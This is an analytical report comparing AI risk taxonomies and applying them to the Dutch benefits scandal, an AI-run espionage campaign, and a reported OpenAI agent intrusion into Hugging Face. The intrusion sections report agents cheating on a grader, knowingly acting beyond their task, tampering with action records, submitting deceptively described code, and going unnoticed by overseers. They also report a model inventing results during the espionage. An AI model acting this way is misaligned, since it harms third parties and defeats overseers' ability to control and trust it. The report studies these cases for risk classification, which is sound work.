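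OpenAI let three outside researchers study about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

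OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

### The six schemes applied

This report's author classified the incidents in the table by interpreting each scheme's definitions. The classifications don't come from the people who wrote the schemes. An asterisk marks an entry that a careful reader could dispute.

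| Scheme | Dutch benefits scandal | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, misuse or structure | Accident* | Misuse | Accident* |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No good fit; organizational risks come closest* | Malicious use | Rogue AIs* |
| TASRA | Worse than expected* | State weaponization* | Bigger than expected* |
| MIT: entity | Human* | Human* | AI* |
| MIT: intent | Unintentional* | Intentional | Intentional* |
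| MIT: timing | After deployment | After deployment | Before deployment* |
| International AI Safety Report | Outside its scope; otherwise a malfunction* | Malicious use | Malfunction, short of loss of control* |
| Google DeepMind | No clear area* | Misuse | Misalignment* |

The espionage campaign is the easiest to classify, with two disputable entries out of eight, compared with seven for the Dutch scandal and eight for the Hugging Face intrusion. All the schemes can classify cases where outsiders deliberately use a product to do harm. Cases where the organisation that built or ran the system may share the blame are much harder to classify.

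### A malfunction or a policy?

The Dutch model was meant to find inaccurate applications. If it directed investigators towards innocent families because of their nationality, it did this badly, which is a reason to call the case a malfunction.

But somebody chose to include citizenship among the inputs. Amnesty International describes racial profiling as "baked into the design". On this view, foreign applicants received higher scores because of that decision, not because of a software fault.

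Amnesty was campaigning for a ban on such systems, so its description is also an argument. The model was also self-learning, which makes the question harder because choosing an input doesn't determine how much weight the model will give it. Officials could have included citizenship without expecting it to count against anyone, and the model could then have learned to associate it with errors. One way to separate the two explanations is to treat the bias as a malfunction if officials would have removed the input after seeing how the scores worked, and as policy if they would have kept it.

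Most of the taxonomies classify the Dutch case differently depending on why officials built the system as they did. Under the division into accidents, misuse and structure, the case is an accident if officials did not intend the false accusations, and misuse if they wanted to single out foreigners. Neither category fits well if officials merely accepted the risk, which is the problem Krueger raised about negligence. The case would be structural if political pressure to catch fraud would have led almost any officials to build a similar system.

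Google DeepMind's scheme covers the case as a malfunction but not as a policy. If the designers would have rejected the weight on citizenship, the bias counts as misalignment, like the biased lending in the company's own example. The model did not understand what it was doing, but Google DeepMind uses "knowing" broadly enough to include a bias that researchers could detect inside a model. If the designers approved of the weight and could have chosen otherwise, the case has no category, because the scheme does not cover harm that a developer accepts.

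The International AI Safety Report would count unintended bias as a malfunction, and its 2025 edition had a heading for it. However, the report covers only general-purpose AI, so a model that scores applications for one benefit falls outside its scope. Hendrycks and colleagues' survey is likewise limited to catastrophes. Its closest category is organizational risks because, as Amnesty International argues, the government did too little to prevent the algorithm from discriminating.

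TASRA has a type for each version of what officials expected, knew or intended. If they expected the model to have a major effect but no serious danger, the harm was worse than expected. If they knew of the danger and carried on, it was wilful indifference. If they intended to harm foreign applicants, it was state weaponization, since they acted for a state. If they saw the model as a minor administrative tool, the harm was bigger than expected. But an analyst can't choose between these types without evidence of what officials thought at the time.

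Under MIT's scheme, the classification depends on which event the coder is classifying. The AI Incident Database gives a system deliberately programmed to be biased as an example of "intentional", and one that develops bias from incomplete training data as an example of "unintentional". The higher scores could therefore be intentional. The false accusations were probably unintentional, because the aim was to find real fraud. "Human" seems the best entity because people chose the input and made the accusations, but a coder who starts from the scores could choose "AI", and one who thinks the officials and the model were jointly responsible could choose "Other".

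Neither explanation makes the problem easy to fix. If officials had deleted the citizenship field, the model could still have used a proxy, such as a postcode that correlates with nationality. And if the model was only a small part of the scandal, a perfectly fair score would not have prevented every false accusation.

### Who carried out the espionage?

Claude did most of the work in the GTG-1002 campaign, but people decided to run it. MIT's definition of a human cause includes the improper use of AI systems, so the campaign's entity should be classified as human.

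A coder who followed the source's wording, as MIT's team did in its repository, could easily reach the other answer. Anthropic often made the AI the subject of a sentence, writing for example that the AI "autonomously discovered vulnerabilities", and the title calls the campaign "AI-orchestrated".

How much of the work the AI did is a poor guide to whether a human or the AI caused the harm. Anthropic contrasts this campaign with a case from June 2025 in which people directed the intrusions much more closely. If the AI's share of the work determined the entity, a crime with the same motive would change from a human cause to an AI cause only because the software had improved, even though the people who chose the victims would be equally responsible in both cases.

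TASRA's questions are about the creators of a technology, so the analyst has to decide what the technology was. The spies built a framework around Claude that broke each attack into tasks. If the framework was the technology, its creators intended harm and the type is state weaponization. If Claude was the technology, its creator was Anthropic, which had foreseen that its models could help attackers but did not intend them to, so the type is wilful indifference. That is a strange label for a company that trains its model to avoid harmful behaviour and banned the attackers' accounts. An attack on 30 organisations may also not be a societal-scale harm.

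The campaign also included a malfunction. Claude overstated its findings, sometimes invented data, and claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. The spies had to check its results, which made the misuse less effective. The usual label leaves out the malfunction, but it matters for forecasting because a more reliable model would have helped these attackers more.

### Did the agents know what they were doing?

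Google DeepMind distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the AI system knows. Early reports suggested the Hugging Face intrusion was a mistake. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task.

However, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote in their transcripts that the attack went beyond what their task allowed. One agent described it as "outside intended scope" but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Another recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a person, but none did.

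This evidence is better at showing that some agents recognised the problem than at showing how many did. The researchers checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for this recognition and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though copies of the same model had joined the attack. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. But OpenAI independently published similar passages in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), including one in which an agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized".

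The agents had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. Most had already worked out the flag by cheating, but they believed that the automatic grader would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how to fool this grader. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method, so the attack could not improve their scores. The agents were wrong about what they would gain, but many recognised that they had no permission for the attack, so "misalignment" fits better than "mistake".

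MIT's intent factor is more ambiguous because it defines an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, without stating whose goal counts. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as unintended, which is true from the company's point of view, but the agents deliberately sought access to Hugging Face's systems as a means to an end. If the entity is AI, it seems natural to use the AI's goal, which makes the intrusion intentional.

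The case resembles what Hendrycks and colleagues call proxy gaming, one form of rogue AI. The score was a proxy for skill at cybersecurity, and the agents went to extremes to raise it. The damage was far from catastrophic, so the case is at most a small example of the risk their survey describes.

The incident easily fits the International AI Safety Report's definition of a malfunction, since the agents behaved in unexpected and harmful ways. Loss of control is harder to judge. For several days, nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack or was directing it, and agents later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. But the report reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI began to contain the agents within a day or so of detecting them and had shut down the research model by 25 July. A reader who thinks a temporary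 loss of control should count could reasonably classify the incident that way.

### Weak organisation and competitive pressure

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Its technical report, along with its shorter account, gives the following sequence:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed unauthorised access to the internet.
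- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call responders advised that stopping the test was not necessary.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity put an internal service out of action. OpenAI repaired it and removed some of the agents' access, but the leaders of the response did not realise how significant the communication between agents was.
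- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. The agents soon built a new message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. These failures fit Hendrycks and colleagues' category of organizational risks. A coder who takes the advice of 27 June as the main cause could also record the entity as human under MIT's scheme.

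The organisation's failures began before the alerts. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for getting around obstacles in ways its developers had not intended. Some of the training tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and faults like these are hard to eliminate when training is so large. The test had a similar flaw, since 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The company therefore helped to produce the misalignment and also failed to contain it.

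"Rogue AIs" and "organizational risks" describe different parts of the same chain of events. The table uses "rogue AIs" because the agents' behaviour distinguishes this case from an ordinary security failure, and OpenAI's explanation of that behaviour begins with the agents: they cheated, persisted with impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. An investigator asking why nobody stopped them could justifiably choose "organizational risks".

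It is also debatable whether the intrusion was an accident. The company did not intend it, but staff knew that agents were misusing internal systems. Calling it an accident conceals any negligence or recklessness on their part, which is why Krueger objected to the term.

The case for competitive pressure is weaker. A company that feared falling behind its rivals might be reluctant to stop its tests, and OpenAI resumed them within a few days of the outage. But OpenAI's explanation does not include competition among the four patterns in the agents' behaviour, and the company says it runs such tests to find out what safeguards a model needs before release. An investigator could show that the risk was structural only with evidence that competition influenced the decision, or that another company in the same position would have done the same.

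Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents had also built improvised message boards, which is weak evidence that the problem goes beyond one company's managers. The common cause could be competition, but it could equally be that developers use similar training methods. Under Google DeepMind's definition, the intrusion itself was not structural, because OpenAI could have prevented it alone. OpenAI's later tests support this, because they showed that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public product.

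Under TASRA, the dispute is instead about what OpenAI expected. The research model was a prototype that the company did not plan to release, and it presumably did not expect a test of the model to have a major effect on society, so the closest type is "bigger than expected". But if the technology is taken to be OpenAI's advanced models in general, the company certainly expected large effects and substantial dangers, and the type becomes "wilful indifference". The involvement of 700 agents does not make this a case of "diffusion of responsibility", because that type depends on which people are accountable for creating the technology, and OpenAI clearly was. As with GTG-1002, the harm may be too small for the scheme.

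### Before or after deployment?

The research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion never had end users, so its part in the attack counts as pre-deployment under the MIT team's definition.

GPT-5.6 Sol did have end users. If we classify the agents by the status of their model, about 95% acted before deployment and about 5% after it. If we classify them by how they were being used, all of them acted before deployment, because all were part of an internal test. The second reading is more sensible because the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in the test ran without the public version's cybersecurity safeguards, which were relevant to this incident.

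The label "before deployment" follows the definition but may mislead. The agents damaged the security of another company that had no part in the test, while the label suggests that developers can still correct a problem before it reaches anyone else. A regulator who looked only at AI products on the market would miss the incident. Google's reviews before some high-risk internal uses address this gap more directly.

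The definition works well for the other two incidents, because Dutch officials were using the scoring model in their daily work and the spies were using a commercial product.

### Do coders agree?

The disputable entries would matter less if trained coders still tended to choose the same labels. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes three schemes that contributors have applied to its reported harms: MIT's, CSET's scheme for harms, and one for the goals, methods and technical failures of AI systems. An automatic process assigns the MIT labels. The database's description of them doesn't give how often the process agrees with human coders, or how often two human coders agree with each other. MIT's team had not tested its scheme on independent users either.

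If someone publishes a rate of agreement between coders, readers can use the label counts to compare it with the agreement expected by chance. The AI Incident Database has classified 988 incidents by entity, intent and timing. If two coders assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as the database and without reading the incidents, their chance of agreeing would be the sum of the squared proportions.

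| Factor | Number of incidents | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699, human 281, other 8 | 58% |
| Intent | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 | 50% |
| Timing | After deployment 958, before deployment 22, other 8 | 94% |

Two coders could therefore agree on the timing of 94% of incidents without knowing anything about them. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If real coders agreed on 97% of timings and 80% of entities, kappa would be about 0.5 in both cases, so the higher agreement on timing would not mean that they coded it more reliably.

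The automatic process labels about 1% of incidents "Other" on each factor, whereas MIT's human coders used that label for 20–30% of the risks in their repository. Actual events may be easier to classify than abstract descriptions of risk. But the Dutch and Hugging Face cases show that an event with a detailed record can still have several defensible labels, so the automatic process may also be giving definite labels to some ambiguous incidents.

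The database labels 416 incidents as intentional, but only 281 of them have a human entity and 8 have "Other", so at least 127 must combine an AI entity with intentional harm. In those incidents, the AI may have pursued a harmful goal, or a criminal may have done so and the AI tool was recorded as the cause. That is the difference between the Hugging Face intrusion and GTG-1002, and it can't be determined from the totals. The database also uses an earlier version of MIT's domains, without the later category for risks from many interacting AI systems, so it has no specific label for what the 700 agents did together.

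The investigations of the intrusion provide some direct evidence of disagreement about motive, although the investigators weren't coding it under any of the six schemes. OpenAI names the search for solutions to the test as a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader. They had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. It found an interest in the grader in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When asked for one primary motive, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers thought the two motives were often hard to separate, and they had no time to check the labels closely.

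They also found that results could change considerably with the strictness of the definition. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. Earlier estimates were around 50%, using looser criteria that included some other ways of deceiving the grader.

In one case, an agent submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description. Two AI analysts examined this behaviour, and the first did not clearly identify it as deception. The second thought even that account might be too severe, because other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues considered the behaviour straightforwardly malicious and deceptive.

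## Whether the old disagreement persists under the new categories

The disagreement over near-term and long-term risks was mainly about which problems deserve attention. If classifying risks by source resolved it, broad taxonomies should now cover both communities' concerns, and people who use the same categories should draw similar conclusions from them. If the disagreement only moved into the new categories, each community will have filled them with its own concerns.

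### Did sorting by source replace the time split?

The new categories do not seem to have simply replaced the old ones. The division into accidents, misuse and structure was complete by 2019, a year before Prunkl and Whittlestone published their criticism of the short-term and long-term labels. Some people used both classifications at the same time. Brundage defined short-term and long-term AI policy in 2017 and was first author of the report on malicious use a year later.

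The stated reasons for later taxonomies are different. The MIT team wanted *The AI risk repository* to reduce confusion over terms such as "privacy". The International AI Safety Report uses its categories to analyse mechanisms of harm, and Google DeepMind grouped risks by how developers can prevent them. None of these reasons is a complaint about time horizons, although "long-term" also has several meanings.

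Avoiding the argument about when superintelligence might arrive was an early attraction of classifying risks by source. Amodei and colleagues came closest to giving this reason in 2016, when they set out to discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence. But there is little sign that it was the main purpose of later schemes.

A division much like the old one continued under other names. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes how writers still separate existential risks from social or ethical risks such as discrimination. Her examples include the 2021 paper by Weidinger and colleagues and a 2022 paper by Hendrycks and Mazeika, so even people who developed taxonomies by source draw the contrast. She also cites a 2023 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher who had left Google to speak openly about existential risk. Hinton said his concerns were different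 from those of Timnit Gebru, a critic of present-day AI, and that he did not consider hers "existentially serious".

Kasirzadeh writes that people usually draw this line according to how far a harm spreads and whether civilisation could recover from it. These criteria are close to what Prunkl and Whittlestone called extremity, one of the four dimensions they found in the old labels. People can still disagree about extremity under a taxonomy that doesn't refer to dates.

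Kasirzadeh suggests two explanations for the gap between the communities working on existential and ethical risks. Arguments about existential risk have mostly concerned an AI agent that acts in an environment and learns from rewards, whereas research on ethical risks covers many other kinds of system. Prominent writers on existential risk also often subscribe to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, or to longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations. Some people who work on ethical risks find these views objectionable or irrelevant. Classifying risks by source can bring all these systems into one taxonomy, but it cannot resolve the ethical disagreement.

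### The five cases compared

The table applies the four questions from the beginning to the five cases. Most of the answers are matters of degree, and another reader could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Case | Separates the four dimensions? | Room for both communities' concerns? | Can two people agree? | Leaves priorities open? | Where time returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, misuse and structure | Yes | Mostly, but bias has no settled place | Often not, as with the Uber crash | Yes | Kilian calls structural risk a near-term challenge |
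| Academic surveys of 2021–2023 | No, most select either current models or very large harms | Rarely within one survey | Better with Weidinger's mechanisms than with TASRA's questions about foresight | Partly, since observed risks receive more discussion | "Observed" and "anticipated" risks |
| *The AI risk repository* | Yes | Yes | Unknown, as the team has not tested it on outsiders | Yes, it records no severity | Stages in the life of a system |
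| International AI Safety Report | Yes in its definitions, less so in its choice of subjects | Yes in 2025, less in 2026 | Often, but it has no rule for overlaps | Mostly, though the choice of subjects directs attention | "Emerging" risks |
| Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Yes in the categories, no in the plans and thresholds | Partly | Not easily, if the answer depends on what a system "knows" | No, because developers use the schemes to decide what to do | Capability thresholds |

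The new categories still include several distinctions related to time, which differ in how much they revive the old split between near-term and long-term risks. The stage in a system's life has little to do with that split. "Observed" and "anticipated" risks differ in certainty, capability thresholds concern capabilities, and the "emerging" risks of the 2026 report combine certainty and capabilities.

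Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted researchers to state which dimension they meant, not to stop talking about time. A capability threshold does this better than the word "long-term" because it specifies which ability an engineer should test for, without implying when a model will have it or how long the damage would last.

Forecasts can affect decisions even if they no longer affect how risks are classified. Suppose AI companies doubled their estimates of how long progress would take. No capability threshold would change, but a company might postpone its preparations for the highest ones and assign more people to faults in current products. Someone who thought the new forecast was wrong would object to that decision as strongly as they would have under the old categories.

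The old clusters can also reappear within a new category. Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment covers biased lending, but its plan excludes such cases because the company does not consider them severe enough. The work under this heading therefore mostly addresses one community's concerns.

The schemes' greatest weakness is that two people can classify the same risk differently. The difficulty has changed since 2017. Brundage needed a forecast to classify unemployment, and nobody could check the forecast at the time. To classify the Dutch benefits scandal, an investigator needs to know what officials intended, and documents and witnesses may reveal this. Evidence can settle some disagreements about sources, but not those caused by a vague definition.

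### Which concerns do taxonomies cover?

*The AI risk repository* records which of its seven domains each document covers. The team found risks it could code in 72 of the 74 documents. The team did not group these by research community, so the grouping below is this report's own. It uses the crosses in the team's tables because some printed percentages do not match them. For example, the April 2025 version lists Critch and Russell at 57%, or four of the seven domains, but marks only three with crosses.

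| Documents | Domains with entries | Domains without entries |
|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell; Hendrycks and colleagues (2023); an earlier work by Kilian (2023) | Misuse, socioeconomic and environmental harm, AI system safety | Discrimination, privacy, misinformation, human-computer interaction |
| McLean (2023) | Socioeconomic and environmental harm, AI system safety | The same four, and misuse |
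| Shevlane and colleagues | Misuse, AI system safety | The same four, and socioeconomic and environmental harm |
| Weidinger and colleagues (2021 and 2022); Shelby and colleagues | All except AI system safety | AI system safety |

These eight documents seem to divide much as the old camps did. Five have no entries in four domains that include bias, leaks of personal data, false information and excessive trust in chatbots. The other three cover all of those subjects but nothing in the domain that includes loss of control. Several of the documents were also influential. For example, the MIT team built its own domains from the scheme that Weidinger and colleagues published in 2022.

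Other documents don't fit this pattern. Another work by Clarke from 2022 covers five of the seven domains, including misinformation and human-computer interaction. The 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues covers all seven, as do a 2024 work by Gabriel and colleagues on AI assistants and a 2024 document by NIST, the US standards agency.

Coverage of a whole domain is a crude measure, though. The AI system safety domain includes both machines that pursue their own goals and ordinary programs that break easily or that nobody can explain. NIST's entries in that domain cover only the difficulty of understanding AI systems. Gabriel and colleagues' entries in the discrimination and toxicity domain concern toxic content, not unfair discrimination. Each document can therefore cover all seven domains while leaving out a central concern of one community.

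A better test uses two of the repository's narrower subdomains, unfair discrimination and AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with people's. The table shows how many documents have entries in each. A cross is unclear in two rows of the team's data. Counting both rows under unfair discrimination gives 63% of documents, the same share that *The AI risk repository* reports.

| | AI pursuing its own goals | No entry on this | Total |
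|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 21 | 24 | 45 |
| No entry on this | 14 | 13 | 27 |
| Total | 35 | 37 | 72 |

If covering discrimination and covering AI with its own goals were unrelated, we would expect about 22 documents (45 × 35 / 72) to cover both. The actual number is 21. Of the documents that cover discrimination, 47% also cover AI with its own goals, compared with 52% of those that don't cover discrimination. Whether a taxonomy includes one concern therefore barely predicts whether it includes the other. If two separate camps had written these documents, far fewer would cover both.

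Of the documents dated up to 2023, 11 of 41 cover both subjects, compared with 10 of 31 later ones, a difference too small to show a clear trend. Broad taxonomies were already combining the two concerns before the international reports and the developers' plans of 2025.

The result applies only to works that set out to classify many kinds of risk. The MIT team excluded documents about a single type of risk, which specialists are most likely to write. This may be why the repository shows so little division, while Roytburg and Miller, who studied thousands of conference papers, found that most collaborations stay within one side.

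A cross also shows only that a document has an entry on a subject, not how much the writers cared about it, and it depends on how the coders classified the entry. Critch and Russell discuss misalignment at length, but their paper has no cross in the category for AI that pursues its own goals, because the coders put its only entry on AI system safety under systems that lack ability or robustness.

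### Shared categories and opposite conclusions

Two people can sort every risk the same way and still want very different policies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, much as the developers do. But they reject the remedies proposed by people who expect superintelligence and prefer measures that make society more resilient. They compare AI to earlier technologies such as electricity, whose effects took decades to spread.

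Two officials may both classify fraud as misuse and still disagree about how to reduce it. One may want to stop criminals from getting capable models, while the other may want banks to improve their checks on unusual payments. The category does not help them choose, because the choice depends on how capable the next models will be, how easily criminals can get a similar model elsewhere, and how well the checks work.

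The forecast matters even more for misalignment. Someone who expects AI to remain under human control, as other machines do, will see a system's resistance to correction as a fault to find and repair in use, while someone who expects superintelligence will want a solution before anyone builds the system. Etzioni and Bostrom had a similar dispute about whether to work on the danger now, and a category called "misalignment" would not have settled it.

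The newer categories make it easier to locate a disagreement. Baum's labels, "presentist" and "futurist", put two people on opposite sides of everything. If they consider accidents, misuse and misalignment separately, they may find that they want the same rules for accidents, differ slightly over misuse, and disagree completely only about misalignment. They could then cooperate on accidents without first agreeing about misalignment.

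### What a survey of severity can show

Classifying risks by source does not settle how bad each one is. One reviewer of the draft Causal Taxonomy suggested recording severity and probability because they matter so much for policy, but *The AI risk repository* leaves that to later work.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the repository, has since surveyed experts on which risks they expect to cause the most severe harm, who is vulnerable, who is responsible, and how far mitigation might reduce the harm. The experts gave separate judgements for two scenarios, business as usual and "pragmatic mitigation".

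The two scenarios can reveal a disagreement that a single rating would hide. For example, two experts might both rate loss of control as catastrophic under business as usual. If one thinks testing and monitoring would prevent it, her rating will fall sharply in the mitigation scenario. If the other thinks a sufficiently capable system would evade both, his rating will barely change. In 2024, Bengio gave disagreement about remedies as one of the reasons experts' views on loss of control differ.

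The spread of answers in any such survey matters as well as the average. If four experts all rate a risk 3 out of 5, the average is 3, but it is also 3 if two rate it 1 and two rate it 5. The first group agrees that the risk is moderate, while the second is as divided as the presentists and futurists were. A ranking by average could therefore place unemployment and loss of control side by side even if experts agreed about one and were divided over the other.

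The old disagreement is only partly about severity. An expert may rate extinction as the worst possible outcome and still work on biased lending, because she considers extinction very unlikely or feels a stronger duty to people being harmed today. Her severity ratings could match those of a colleague who has devoted his career to preventing an AI takeover.

### Does one concern crowd out the other?

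The old disagreement was bitter partly because each side thought it was competing with the other for attention. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the complaint that worries about existential risk are "a distraction from the very real problems" of existing AI. Some futurists thought the problems they worried about were far more important than any present ones.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint in survey experiments, which they reported in their 2025 article, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophes but remained concerned about immediate harms.

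The survey experiments are good evidence against a strong version of the complaint, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and use it up on superintelligence. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because they did not measure budgets, staff or space in reports, where a classification is most likely to influence who gets what. A person can worry about two things at once, but a regulator that assigns ten inspectors to powerful models has ten fewer for credit scoring. The International AI Safety Report made a similar trade-off in 2026, when it dropped the heading for bias to concentrate on emerging risks.

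### Present harms that add up to a catastrophe

The best case that the debate has moved on comes from work that connects present harms to the most extreme outcomes. Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe:

- On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event leads to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In a well-known thought experiment of Bostrom's, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips eliminates people because they might switch it off and because it can use their bodies as raw material.
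- On the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until some further event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

The philosopher Toby Ord defined existential catastrophes as decisive moments in history, which largely excludes the accumulative hypothesis. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative path to climate change, where no single greenhouse gas emission does much harm, but together they can change the climate irreversibly.

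Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to explain how small harms could grow. A disturbance, such as a fault in an AI model, starts in one place and spreads to other systems that depend on that model. Feedback then makes it larger, as when one program uses another's wrong output and passes on a bigger error. Eventually the whole network crosses a threshold and changes abruptly. She gives the more familiar example of a power station whose failure spreads through an electrical grid.

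Her main illustration is an imagined world in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into homes through connected refrigerators and mirrors, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Nearly all these problems appear on ordinary lists of social risks, and none requires a superintelligence.

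The scenario makes the path easier to imagine but doesn't show how likely it is. Kasirzadeh presents it as a thought experiment, and her diagram of the two hypotheses has no units of time.

A simple invented model shows what the argument depends on. Let society begin with a reserve of 100 points, which represents its ability to absorb shocks. AI-related disruptions cost *d* points a year, and repairs restore *r* points. As long as damage exceeds repairs, the reserve after *n* years is

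100 − *n*(*d* − *r*).

Suppose disruption does 6 points of damage a year (*d*) and repairs restore 4 (*r*), so a reserve that starts at 100 falls by 2 points a year. A financial crisis that removes 50 points is survivable in year 10, when 80 points are left, but causes a collapse in year 30, when only 40 are left, even though no single year of disruption looked dangerous. If repairs equal the damage, the reserve stays at 100 and the crisis is survivable in any year.

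The model provides a reply to the Long-Term Future Fund's critic, who thought that unemployment's small effect on the far future did not make it central to humanity's survival. If harms accumulate, judging each problem separately is misleading, because each can be small while their sum is fatal. The critic could still reply that societies usually repair damage faster than it accumulates. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but expects fragility to increase overall in the accumulative scenario. She leaves how to set the critical threshold to other research.

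That is a more useful disagreement than one about whether a harm is near or distant. Economists can study how quickly workers who lose their jobs to automation find new ones, and political scientists can study whether trust in elections recovers after a scandal over fake videos. Their results would be relevant both to people who care about the present victims and to those who care mainly about a collapse decades later.

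*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that even incremental progress in AI could cause an existential catastrophe as people slowly lose influence over the economy and other systems society depends on. This could result from present trends and incentives, without hostile machines, a sudden jump or any single transformative advance. Unlike Kasirzadeh's scenario, this one doesn't need a final event to bring down a weakened society, because the loss of influence itself leads to the catastrophe.

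Both accounts help classify job losses, which writers have variously classed as near-term, medium-term and long-term. If companies replace most of their workers with AI, the workers lose their income immediately. They also lose political power, because a government that no longer depends on their labour and taxes has less reason to listen to them. Job loss is then both an ordinary social harm and an early step towards losing control, so writers don't have to assign it a single time horizon.

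The policies overlap less. To prevent gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues call for more research and data, international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major changes in society. Many people who work on present harms would support some of these, such as better data on automation. But Kulveit and colleagues justify them by the danger to humanity's future, and someone who doubts that danger may prefer to respond to job losses with retraining and unemployment benefits instead.

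### Gradual risks are hard to sort by source

Accounts that connect the two communities' concerns are also among the hardest to classify by source. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* rates gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents, and non-linear, meaning that effects need not be proportional to their causes. It lists the entity as "variable", where most risks would have a human or an AI system. The paper traces one path from capable AI to widespread use, then to job losses, and finally to people being unable to afford basic needs. Much of the work to prevent harm would come late in this chain, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can still meet their needs.

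The MIT coders had the same difficulty. The journal version of *The AI risk repository* lists "Other" as the entity for half of its entries on loss of human agency, up from 45% in the 2025 version. The rest are split almost equally between humans and AI systems. Google DeepMind would call the process structural, and the International AI Safety Report would discuss most of it under human autonomy. Both labels indicate that the harm comes from interactions among many people and systems, but neither identifies a source as "misuse" does, and an analyst still has to find out which interaction to change.

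The dispute about AI progress also persists in these accounts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) places both Kasirzadeh's scenario and the one by Kulveit and colleagues in a wider group of scenarios that assume, openly or implicitly, that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is compatible with Kulveit and colleagues' claim that no single transformative advance is necessary, because many small advances can add up to a large one. But the argument still depends on a forecast. Someone who expects progress to stall can accept that automation weakens workers' influence and still believe the process will stop long before people lose control.
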